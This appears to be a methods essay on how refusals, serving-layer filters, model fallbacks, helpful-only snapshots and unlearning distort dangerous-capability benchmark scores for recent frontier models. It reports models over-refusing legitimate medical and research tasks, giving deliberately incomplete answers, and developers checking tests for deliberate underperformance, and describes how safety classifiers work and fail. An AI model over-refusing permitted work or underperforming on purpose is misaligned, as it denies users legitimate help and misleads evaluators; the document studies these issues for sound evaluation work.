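RareBench, the rare-disease test, supports almost no conclusion about Fable 5's ability because the model refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. One further response was unreadable, which left six usable ones. Four of the six had the correct first diagnosis, so accuracy is 67% on the usable responses, compared with the reported 0.36% on all cases. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 90%. If the model had answered the refused cases, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 0.4%, with all of them wrong, to 99.7%, with all of them correct.

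In the repeat run with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 scored 39.4%, which is higher than any other model's score on the full benchmark. But that score covers only the 104 cases that Fable 5 answered. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against treating those cases as representative, and they don't report how the other models did on them, so the score doesn't show how Fable 5's ability compares with theirs.

### Refusals in the general capability index

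None of these benchmarks tests weapons knowledge, so refusals can distort the general capability index as well as the hazard score. Ren and colleagues' capabilities score includes MedQA as one of its twelve benchmarks. Any index that included MedQA and counted refusals as wrong would understate Fable 5's medical knowledge by roughly 17 points.

Broader indices have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the widely used Intelligence Index, tested Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes flagged questions to the older Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The published score of 64.9 therefore combines results from both models. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no such switching in their tests, where all 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name. A researcher who paired their hazard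 score with the Artificial Analysis index score would be combining results from two different systems in one data point.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. It also reports that Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

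Refusals on benchmarks in the capability index lower a model's index score and move its point to the left. If the index is the mean of two benchmarks and refusals lower a model's score on one of them by 18 points, the index falls by 9 points. With a regression slope of 0.7, the model's predicted hazard score then falls by 6.3 points. If the model was tested on hazards without refusals, its residual rises by the same amount, and it would look unusually dangerous for its general capability.

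If refusals lower a model's scores on both the hazard evaluation and the general capability measure, its point on a plot of the two moves down and to the left, roughly along the trend line. The correlation may then stay high even though a very capable model looks mediocre.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two unfinished versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biology filter switched off. It ran the later checkpoint at least ten times on each of four question-and-answer tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology more broadly, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and World Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

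| Test | Checkpoint's score (%) | Checkpoint's refusals (%) | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen | 64.7 | 0.1 | Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
| Molecular Biology | 56.2 | 0 | Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Virology | 52.0 | 0 | None |
| World Class Bio | 53.2 | 4.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (each refused about 16%) |

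On the Human Pathogen test, Opus 4 has a higher corrected score than the checkpoint, but the bounds on its score run from under 10% to over 96%. Opus 4 is also a much older model, so its lead on fewer than a tenth of the questions probably comes more from which questions it answered than from greater knowledge of pathogens.

GPT-5.4's corrected score was somewhat higher than the checkpoint's 64.7%. If it had scored exactly 64.7% on the questions it answered, its raw accuracy would be about 42% and its upper bound about 77%. The actual figures would be a little higher, but the checkpoint's score still falls well inside the interval, so the test can't establish which of the two knows more about pathogens.

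GPT-5.4 ranks above the checkpoint on World Class Bio when refusals are excluded, but below it when they count as wrong. It scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, and about 48% with refusals counted as wrong. The checkpoint's published score is 53.2%. Even if that figure excludes refusals, counting them as wrong would leave the checkpoint with at least 50.6%.

Even a few refusals can change a ranking when scores are close. Reflection did not record refusals on the Human Pathogen test, so any refusal counted as a wrong answer. Beam ranked first of 13 models with 61.0%, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. Each model made 300 attempts, so Beam's lead was one answer. On World Class Bio, where Reflection recorded refusals, Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Correcting for refusals raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth.

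### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio combines several of its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch's ECI. Refusals count against a model's total. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks.

On a plot against a general index, such a family would seem to become less capable in biology as it became more capable overall. A reader who concluded that the developer had learned to separate dangerous ability from general ability would be partly right about the public version, which gives users less help. But the apparent decline is not evidence that the newer model knows less biology.

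SecureBio runs all models in identical configurations to make the scores comparable. This removes differences in the test set-up, but one model can still refuse a prompt that another answers. SecureBio maintains that biological capability is still rising clearly across model generations, despite the drops. That is plausible, but the trend across many models can rise even if individual scores have large errors, and the residuals depend on those scores.

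### When the correction fails

Corrected accuracy can be biased because models don't refuse questions at random. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused were for Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. This implies it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. On the image part of MedXpertQA, 62.5% of the questions it refused were in the basic-science category, compared with a baseline share of 13.6%.

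A tester can partly fix this by correcting each category's score for refusals separately and weighting the results by each category's share of the test. Suppose Fable 5 scored 95% on the Step 1 questions it answered and 97.9% on the others. The weighted estimate for MedQA would be 96.3% instead of 96.6%, a small change because the model did well in both categories. The adjustment matters more when a model's accuracy varies widely between subjects.

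Weighting by category can't remove selection inside a category. One part of RareBench contained three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Fable 5 answered two and refused the third. Okonkwo and colleagues also tested whether the mention of early death, the length of the symptom list or the prompt's wording explained the RareBench refusals, and none explained much. The source of the cases predicted refusal best. In the repeat run, Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders, but only 48.8% from another collection. (The paper assigns these rates to the original prompt, but together they add up to the 1,011 refusals in the repeat run.)

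Whether a model refuses a question may depend more on the question's wording than on its difficulty. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates on the legitimate tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and most combinations refused them at least as often as the tasks with concealed hazards. The two rates correlated at 0.91, which LatchBio attributes to alarming words. If words such as "pathogen" trigger refusals, the refused questions will come disproportionately from the subjects that a hazard test is meant to cover, even if they are no harder than the rest.

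#### Declining the hard questions

Corrected accuracy also rises when a model declines questions it would get wrong. A model that can answer 60 of 100 questions scores 60% if it attempts them all. If it declines 20 that it would have failed, its raw accuracy is still 60%, but its corrected accuracy rises to 75%. The bounds, at 60% and 80%, still contain the true figure. Fable 5's refusals on MedQA don't fit this pattern, since most of the refused questions were easy for the other three models, but a tester can't assume the same of other models or benchmarks.

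How a refusal should be scored depends on why the model declined. Weidener and colleagues sort refusals by their stated reason, separating claims of inability from appeals to a safety policy. If the model really lacks the ability, its refusal should count as a wrong answer, because excluding it would hide the weakness the test is meant to find. But a model may also claim inability when it is following a safety rule, so the stated reason isn't conclusive.

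#### Refusals that contain answers

Some refusals contain part of the answer. SecureBio saw this on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model plans and carries out steps of a protein-design project. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint once declined to recommend a design tool for a dangerous purpose, then listed several correct tools as general information. On one task it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points. Corrected accuracy is undefined for that task because excluding refusals leaves no runs to score. The external filter was off, so these refusals must have come from the model itself. They are good evidence that training a model to refuse can leave its knowledge intact.

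Scoring every stated refusal as zero would therefore set the lower bound below the ability already evident in the model's responses. It is better to grade whatever the response contains and record the refusal separately. The same applies to blocked answers that a tester can still see. Of Fable 5's 305 refusals on the text part of MedXpertQA, 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning.

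The opposite error occurs when a model gives a deliberately incomplete answer without refusing. On RefusalBench's most dangerous tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused outright in 6.4% of its responses, but in 64.3% it did part of the task and left out important elements. Nine of the 18 frontier models often gave partial answers like these. A yes-or-no count of refusals misses them. On a hazard test they would lose marks as ordinary mistakes, and the correction would not restore those marks.

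#### Borrowing a refusal rate from another test

If a hazard benchmark doesn't report refusals, correcting its scores with a refusal rate from elsewhere is risky. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's requests about harmless human proteins, but no more than 35.9% of BioTIER's high-risk requests when Reflection tested it. The tests differ in their prompts, in how they define a refusal and possibly in the service that ran the model, so a refusal rate from one can't be used for the other. Refusal rates can also change with the scaffold.

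### Choosing between raw scores, corrected scores and bounds

Raw accuracy is the right score for measuring what an ordinary user can get from the deployed version. The tester should still publish the refusal rate, because a safeguard that someone might bypass calls for different precautions than a gap in knowledge does.

Corrected accuracy is a reasonable estimate of a model's underlying knowledge when refusals are rare. At a 5% refusal rate, even a 40-point difference in accuracy between answered and refused questions would make the estimate wrong by only 2 points. At higher refusal rates, the estimate needs support, such as evidence that other models found the refused questions no harder than the rest.

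Bounds are safer when the refusal rate is large compared with the gap between the models. SecureBio fades the points on its charts when a model refuses more than 25% of a test and adds a warning sign above 90%. These fixed limits are easy to apply, but they don't suit every comparison. Fable 5's first place on MedXpertQA is secure even though it refused 12.4% of the questions, while a single refusal could reverse the order of Beam and GLM-5.2. To compare two models directly, a tester can also score both on the questions that neither refused, although the result applies only to those questions.

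A researcher should calculate the range of correlations that the bounds allow. In the invented panel where only the strongest model refused 60% of the questions, that model's bounds are 30.4% and 90.4%, so the Spearman correlation could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00. When several models refuse, the researcher has to try the combinations of lower and upper bounds. Setting all the models to their lower bounds and then all to their upper bounds may miss the extremes, because one model's true score may be near its lower bound while another's is near its upper bound.

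Excluding the models that refuse most would give a narrower range, but it could now remove the frontier models of greatest interest. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, refused all of its long-horizon biology tasks and nearly all of its biosecurity tasks. Excluding such models also reduces the spread of ability in the panel, so random error affects the correlation more. Only answers to the refused questions can narrow the bounds without new assumptions, and the most direct way to get them is to test a helpful-only version of the same model.

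## Helpful-only and deployed versions of the same model

One model name can refer to several systems that would score differently on the same hazard test. Developers keep some of these systems for internal use and sell others, which they may change after release. Two researchers can therefore report different hazard scores under the same model name without either making a mistake.

### Five versions and what their scores measure

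Helpful-only and deployed versions of a model differ in how the developer trained the weights (the numbers a model learns) and in what software runs between the weights and the user.

| Version | What the developer has done | What its hazard score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trained it to predict text, but not to follow instructions | Knowledge in the weights, as far as a test can reach it without instructions |
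| Helpful-only version | Trained it to follow instructions, but not to refuse harmful ones | What the model could do for someone who met no refusals |
| Safety-trained weights | Also trained it to refuse harmful requests | What a user could get if the filters failed or were absent |
| Safety-trained weights with filters | Added separate software that checks requests and answers | What the public can get from the model |
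| Product with a fallback | Set it to pass some requests to another model | What the public can get from the service, whichever model answers |

For an open-weight model, the public gets the safety-trained weights themselves, because anyone who runs the files can leave out the filters.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical filter for cyber attacks. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block.

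Even the deployed version can behave differently depending on the user and the interface. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that claude.ai adds to conversations, so results from the website may not match those from the API. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk.

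Safeguards also change over time. When SecureBio repeated its BioTIER tests over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, because Google had introduced refusals at the interface. Its answers to harmless prompts did not change. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts than before, and Claude Opus 4.8's refusals barely changed. A hazard score for a deployed version therefore needs a test date and a description of how the tester accessed the model.

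### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

The same model can get very different hazard scores under its two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The fallback to Opus 4.8 that affected Fable 5's general index also applies to cyber requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

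On a plot of cyber scores against general capability, Fable 5 would have roughly the capability index of a new model and the cyber score of an old one. Mythos 5's scores show that the underlying weights have hacking skills, so it would be a mistake to read Fable 5's negative residual as evidence that Anthropic had built a strong general model that was weak at hacking.

A fallback is harder to notice in a correlation than a refusal. If the strongest model in the invented panel of eight sends every hazard question to the model with index 6, it scores 63% instead of 76%, and the Spearman correlation falls only from 1.00 to 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.50 when the strongest model refused 60% of the questions. A score of 63% is also plausible for a model of that general level, so it doesn't look like an error.

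Some safeguards are also hidden from the tester. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that quietly limited its help with frontier AI development, without refusing or switching to another model. After an angry public reaction, Anthropic replaced this safeguard within 48 hours with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested those skills before the change could have recorded poor answers but no refusals.

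Safeguards may also affect the general index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 engineering and science tasks that a model carries out through a command line. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on it, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain some of it. But Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, by 45% to 42%, and some of the tasks involve computational biology, which Fable's filters might block.

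### When a plot mixes versions

A fair plot would use the same version of each model on both axes, but published scores often make this impossible. A developer preparing for the worst case tests a helpful-only or unfiltered version for hazards, while an outside organisation compiling a general index usually has access only to the deployed version. If the deployed version scores lower on the index, the hazard score looks too high relative to the model's general capability, as it does when a model refuses questions on ordinary benchmarks.

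The problem is worse when developers follow different practices. Suppose Company A made the models with index values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the invented panel and publishes helpful-only hazard scores. Company B made the other four and publishes only deployed scores, which are 30% lower than the true ones because of refusals.

| Index | Company | True accuracy (%) | Published score (%) | Residual from the published scores |
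|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 30 | 21.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | A | 36 | 36.0 | +6.1 |
| 3 | B | 45 | 31.5 | −4.9 |
| 4 | A | 50 | 50.0 | +7.2 |
| 5 | B | 58 | 40.6 | −8.7 |
| 6 | A | 63 | 63.0 | +7.3 |
| 7 | B | 72 | 50.4 | −11.8 |
| 8 | A | 76 | 76.0 | +7.4 |

The correlations remain high, at 0.93 for Spearman and 0.89 for Pearson. But every model from Company A now lies above the regression line and every model from Company B lies below it. Company A appears to build unusually dangerous models only because it published the more revealing test.

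Mixing versions probably distorts the correlation most among the strongest models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, reports that the gap in dangerous capability between Llama-3 models with and without safeguards widens with model size. If closed models behave similarly, hazard scores would rise less steeply with general capability for deployed versions than for helpful-only versions.

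### Which versions developers test

In current system cards, the version can change from one test to the next. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the following:

| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Expert trials on biological and chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | The earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5.1 |
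| Cyber attack | Mythos 5.1 |
| Automated influence campaigns | Helpful-only version |
| Anthropic's own version of the ECI | Mythos 5.1 |
| Ordinary benchmarks | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, depending on the benchmark |

Anthropic switched to the earlier snapshot because refusals were lowering the scores. But in its summary of the same results, it says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. A researcher who read only the summary would record the wrong version for several scores.

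Anthropic reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1 on the Virology Capabilities Test and an index value of 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0). The 58% may come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, so plotting it against the index value could combine two stages of training in a single point. SecureBio's 52.0% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint comes from another kind of version, safety-trained weights with the filter off, which makes the six-point gap between the two models hard to interpret.

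The version tested also varies among Anthropic's earlier releases. Anthropic compares the cyber skills of Opus 4.8 with those of its predecessor "when operating without safeguards". Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of checking that model's tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The company sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from four versions, all under the name Opus 4.6: two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only snapshot.

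OpenAI left out the system-level safeguards in its main tests of how Astra handles harmful requests, to check that the model's own behaviour met its standard. It also left them out when testing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Classifiers also protect the public version, so these results describe the safety-trained weights, not the product. The tests measure willingness to help, so they can't replace a test of hazardous ability.

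OpenAI adds that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. This makes sense for comparing Astra with the models people use now. But a researcher who collects scores from successive system cards could find two values under the same model name, and should record which document each came from.

FAR.AI found that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only tests with safeguards in place. This evidence is old and concerns a much older model, but it matters for any panel that still includes Gemini 1.5 scores.

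Anthropic generally takes scores for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, so even a single comparison table can mix versions.

### GPT-5.5 with filters off, GPT-5.4 with filters on

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 show how different safeguards can confound a comparison between two models from the same developer. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the external filter off, but the BioTIER refusal figures it used for GPT-5.4 included the effect of that model's safety classifiers.

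GPT-5.4 refused more of the dangerous BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.5 did. This could mean that GPT-5.5 had weaker refusal training, or only that one model had a filter and the other did not. SecureBio concluded that the result gives no clear evidence of how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment.

The same doubt applies to the Human Pathogen test, where GPT-5.4 refused far more often than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. If a filter caused most of GPT-5.4's refusals, a plot that counted refusals as wrong answers would show a large rise in pathogen knowledge between the two models, but much of that rise would come from the change in testing set-up.

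Even with the filter off, GPT-5.5 was not a helpful-only model. The checkpoint fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at a task that involved evading the screening of DNA orders, and it refused most runs on many of the protein-design tasks. Three SecureBio biologists also talked with the checkpoints for about 22 hours, but the checkpoints refused so often that the biologists found it difficult to establish the full extent of the models' virology knowledge. Refusals were rare on the question-and-answer tests, so those scores are much better evidence of knowledge than the scores on the DNA-screening and protein-design tasks.

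A tester needs access to both versions to separate these effects. In its statement of principles, SecureBio commits to testing a snapshot as close as possible to the deployed version and to asking for one without filters or safety training. It also commits to disclosing which configurations it had for each evaluation and to saying publicly when its access was insufficient. Readers can see the GPT-5.5 problem only because of this disclosure.

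### Responses that never reach the user

Filters can account for much of a deployed model's apparent safety. *FUSE* measured this on 12 commercial models from four developers, using the standard customer interfaces. It assessed knowledge, defence and harm separately because a model can contain extensive knowledge and still refuse, or refuse often and still give dangerous answers when it complies.

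In the knowledge test, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Most cover the basic science behind the hazards, and only 304 concern hazards specifically. In the defence test, an automated attacker ran 298 five-turn scenarios against each model, adapting its requests to the replies, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how well the safeguards held. In the harm test, each model received 200 open-ended technical questions, and when it complied, the judge scored how usable the dangerous content in its answer was.

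Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same estimated knowledge, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2. Much of that gap came from empty responses. Opus 4 returned nothing in 67.8% of turns in the defence dialogues, Opus 4.5 in 78.5% and Opus 4.8 in 78.6%. The rate was 28.0% for GPT-5.5, 15.0% for GPT-5.4 and under 3% for the other seven models.

The empty responses came without an error message. *FUSE* infers that filters in the serving layer, the software that delivers a model's output to the user, removed the text. This is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it from the responses alone. *FUSE* gave empty responses a nearly perfect defence score, which suits a measure of what the public can get but reveals little about the model itself.

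| Model | Defence score, all 298 dialogues | Dialogues with no empty turn | Score on those dialogues | Score if wholly empty dialogues count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.9 | 76 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.6 | 37 | 98.8 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.6 | 57 | 98.5 | 23.7 |

On the dialogues with no empty turn, Opus 4's lead over DeepSeek-V3's overall score shrinks from about 30 points to 9. Opus 4.5 and 4.8 still do very well, which suggests that their own refusals are strong. But a filter is more likely to block an alarming conversation than a mild one, so these dialogues may have been the easier ones. The last column is a deliberately pessimistic bound.

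Across the 12 models, the rate of empty turns correlates with the defence score at 0.935. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring rule, which gives empty turns high marks. The correlation still means that the defence ranking can't be treated as a measure of how well developers trained their models to refuse.

Filtering also changes the ranking on harm. *FUSE* scores harm by multiplying the share of questions a model complied with by the average severity of those answers. Opus 4.8 scores 63.9 and GPT-5.5 scores 64.1, so a customer would find them about equally risky. But Opus 4.8 openly refused only 1.0% of the questions and returned nothing on 17.0%, while GPT-5.5 openly refused 9.0% and returned nothing on about 3%.

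Treating each missing response as an answer of the model's average severity gives scores of 77.2 for Opus 4.8 and 66.3 for GPT-5.5. This probably overstates the harm, because some of the missing responses might have been refusals. The judge also scored harmful answers 18.4 points higher than three human experts did, and it gave GPT models harsher scores than other judge models did. The harsher scoring of GPT models would make the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 look smaller than it is.

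Missing responses could also lower the knowledge scores, because *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a wrong answer. Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the biology questions, while the older Opus 4.5 scored 84.7%. The drop may reflect a real difference in knowledge or more filtering of the newer model.

### Publishing scores before and after safeguards

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, released when OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were current, argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. A low score after safeguards could mean that the model has little relevant knowledge or that the safeguards work. If the model has little relevant knowledge, the score doesn't show whether the same safeguards would hold for a more capable successor. If a company publishes only the later score, readers can't tell how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

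FAR.AI found that companies' practices varied widely at the time. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not published results with safeguards, and Google had done the reverse for Gemini 1.5. A plot built from these companies' own hazard results would have had the same flaw as the plot of Company A and Company B.

To illustrate the proposal, FAR.AI measured accuracy on the chemistry part of WMDP, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

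| Model | WMDP chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous when compared only on accuracy. Compliance alone makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 answered chemistry questions far more accurately and would be a greater concern if someone stole its weights. FAR.AI sorted the models using cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, but described both as arbitrary.

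FAR.AI had no access to models without safeguards, so these are not true before-and-after scores. It tested the public versions and assumed that WMDP questions were too mild to trigger a refusal. That assumption was plausible for 2024 models but would be a poor one now that Fable 5 refuses questions from medical exams. Anyone repeating the tests would need a helpful-only version or at least a count of refusals.

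Anthropic has since published results closer to the proposal for at least one test, which covered automated influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 remained well below the ability needed to run an operation on its own, while the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only result shows that the model lacked this ability, which the refusal alone could not show.

### Does helpful-only training change ability?

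A helpful-only version is trained differently from the deployed model, so the two may differ in knowledge, judgement or care, and not only in refusals.

Anthropic's experience partly supports this objection. Its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Experts who worked with it found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more and dose figures that were guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 as well, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot, and later training could have added skills it lacked.

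All of this suggests that the helpful-only scores are too low, but safety training might bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If it makes a model slightly less accurate, as the earlier study of GPT-4 suggested, the helpful-only version will do better than the deployed version would without refusals. Someone who got around the safeguards would be using the deployed version, so the helpful-only score would overstate what that person could get from the model.

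Developers could estimate these side effects by giving both versions an ordinary test that neither refuses. Suppose the helpful-only version scores 80% on it and the deployed version 82%, while on a hazard test they score 70% and 45%. The ordinary test suggests that the helpful-only version is about 2 points weaker for reasons unrelated to refusals. The safeguards would then be lowering the hazard score by about 27 points, rather than the 25 points between the two versions' scores. This assumes the side effect is the same size on both tests, which may not hold if helpful-only training mainly affects judgement in long, open-ended work.

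Anthropic believes that the problems with its helpful-only version do not significantly affect its conclusions. Although the company is judging its own tests, its assessment is credible for question-and-answer scores, which an occasional refusal would lower by a point or two. It is less secure for expert trials, because participants have to rely on the model's judgement as well as its facts. GPT-5.4's refusals on the Human Pathogen test left a 35-point range of uncertainty. For measuring what a model knows, a helpful-only score with a small and partly understood error is much better than a deployed score with an error that large.

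The general index should come from the same helpful-only snapshot as the hazard scores, so that any loss of ability affects both. Outside researchers can rarely arrange this. For Anthropic's recent models, they could use Mythos scores for both measures and leave Fable out, provided they check each hazard score for the helpful-only substitutions that Anthropic describes.

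## Unlearned and data-filtered models as outliers

A helpful-only version of a model may answer questions that the deployed version refuses, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Data filtering keeps certain facts out of a model's training data, while unlearning tries to remove them after the model has learned them.

On a plot of hazard scores against general capability, successful unlearning or data filtering moves a model's point almost straight down. Hazard questions depend on a small, specialised part of a model's training data, while a general capability index averages over many subjects unrelated to weapons. The point also moves slightly left if either method damages harmless knowledge that the index tests.

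Unlearning or data filtering can lower a model's WMDP score only to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, so a model that would have scored 75% can lose about 50 points, but one that would have scored 30% can lose only about 5. Unlearned and filtered models therefore stand out most among the strongest models in a panel.

### RMU, the method released with WMDP

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024 with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to produce a response. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for other text.

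The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2$$

*t* is a token of text, and *M* is the model's activations at one chosen layer, before (old) and after (new) the change. The vector **u** points in a fixed random direction, and *c* sets its length. The first penalty pulls the activations on hazardous text towards this meaningless vector, which later layers process poorly. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The hazardous text came from biology papers and documents on GitHub.

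| Model | WMDP biology, before → after (%) | WMDP cyber, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

After RMU, all three models scored between 30% and 34% on biology, whatever their general level. Yi-34B had started highest and fell furthest.

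The drop also occurred on unpublished questions. Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on WMDP biology, both before and after unlearning.

"The WMDP Benchmark" did not apply the unlearning method RMU to chemistry, because the safety benefit might not have outweighed the damage to general ability. After unlearning in other subjects, Yi-34B's score on the chemistry part of WMDP fell only from 58.6% to 55.4%. The treated Yi-34B would be an outlier on a biology plot but fairly ordinary on a chemistry plot, so researchers need to record which subject a treatment targeted as well as which model received it.

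### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Measuring the effect of filtering requires two models that differ only in their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained a set of such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion included a large share of scientific and instructional material.

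Both filters flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the last phase it removed only the flagged documents that a small classifier also rejected, which were 4.96% of that phase's documents.

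O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the hazard test. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They made two stricter versions, each with a chance score of 25%. The first removes questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. The second, a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, measures how likely the model finds each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

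For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the finished, unfiltered model. Like RMU, it scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a page published with the models by the research group that led the work, gives these scores:

| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice (%) | WMDP biology, cloze (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
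|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with extra adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |

The strong filter brought the cloze score down to chance. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points, and the strong filter removed 7.6 of them. The weak filter appears to remove slightly more, but each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the data don't show which filter works better.

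The general scores barely changed, but their average could hide small losses on individual tests. Under the weak filter, the average rose by 1.8 points, almost entirely because of one test that asks the model to predict the last word of a passage. Under the strong filter, MMLU fell by 1.7 points. Among the four models in the first section, each additional point on MMLU went with about 0.7 points on WMDP biology. At that rate, the MMLU loss would explain only about 1.2 points of the 7.6-point drop on WMDP biology.

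O'Brien and colleagues deliberately kept their models weak. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP biology test and used the rest of their compute for the filtering experiments. The filtered models therefore lie at the low end of any current plot of hazard scores against general capability, where there is little hazardous knowledge to lose. Filtering lowered their scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points, while the unlearning method RMU lowered Yi-34B's by 45.

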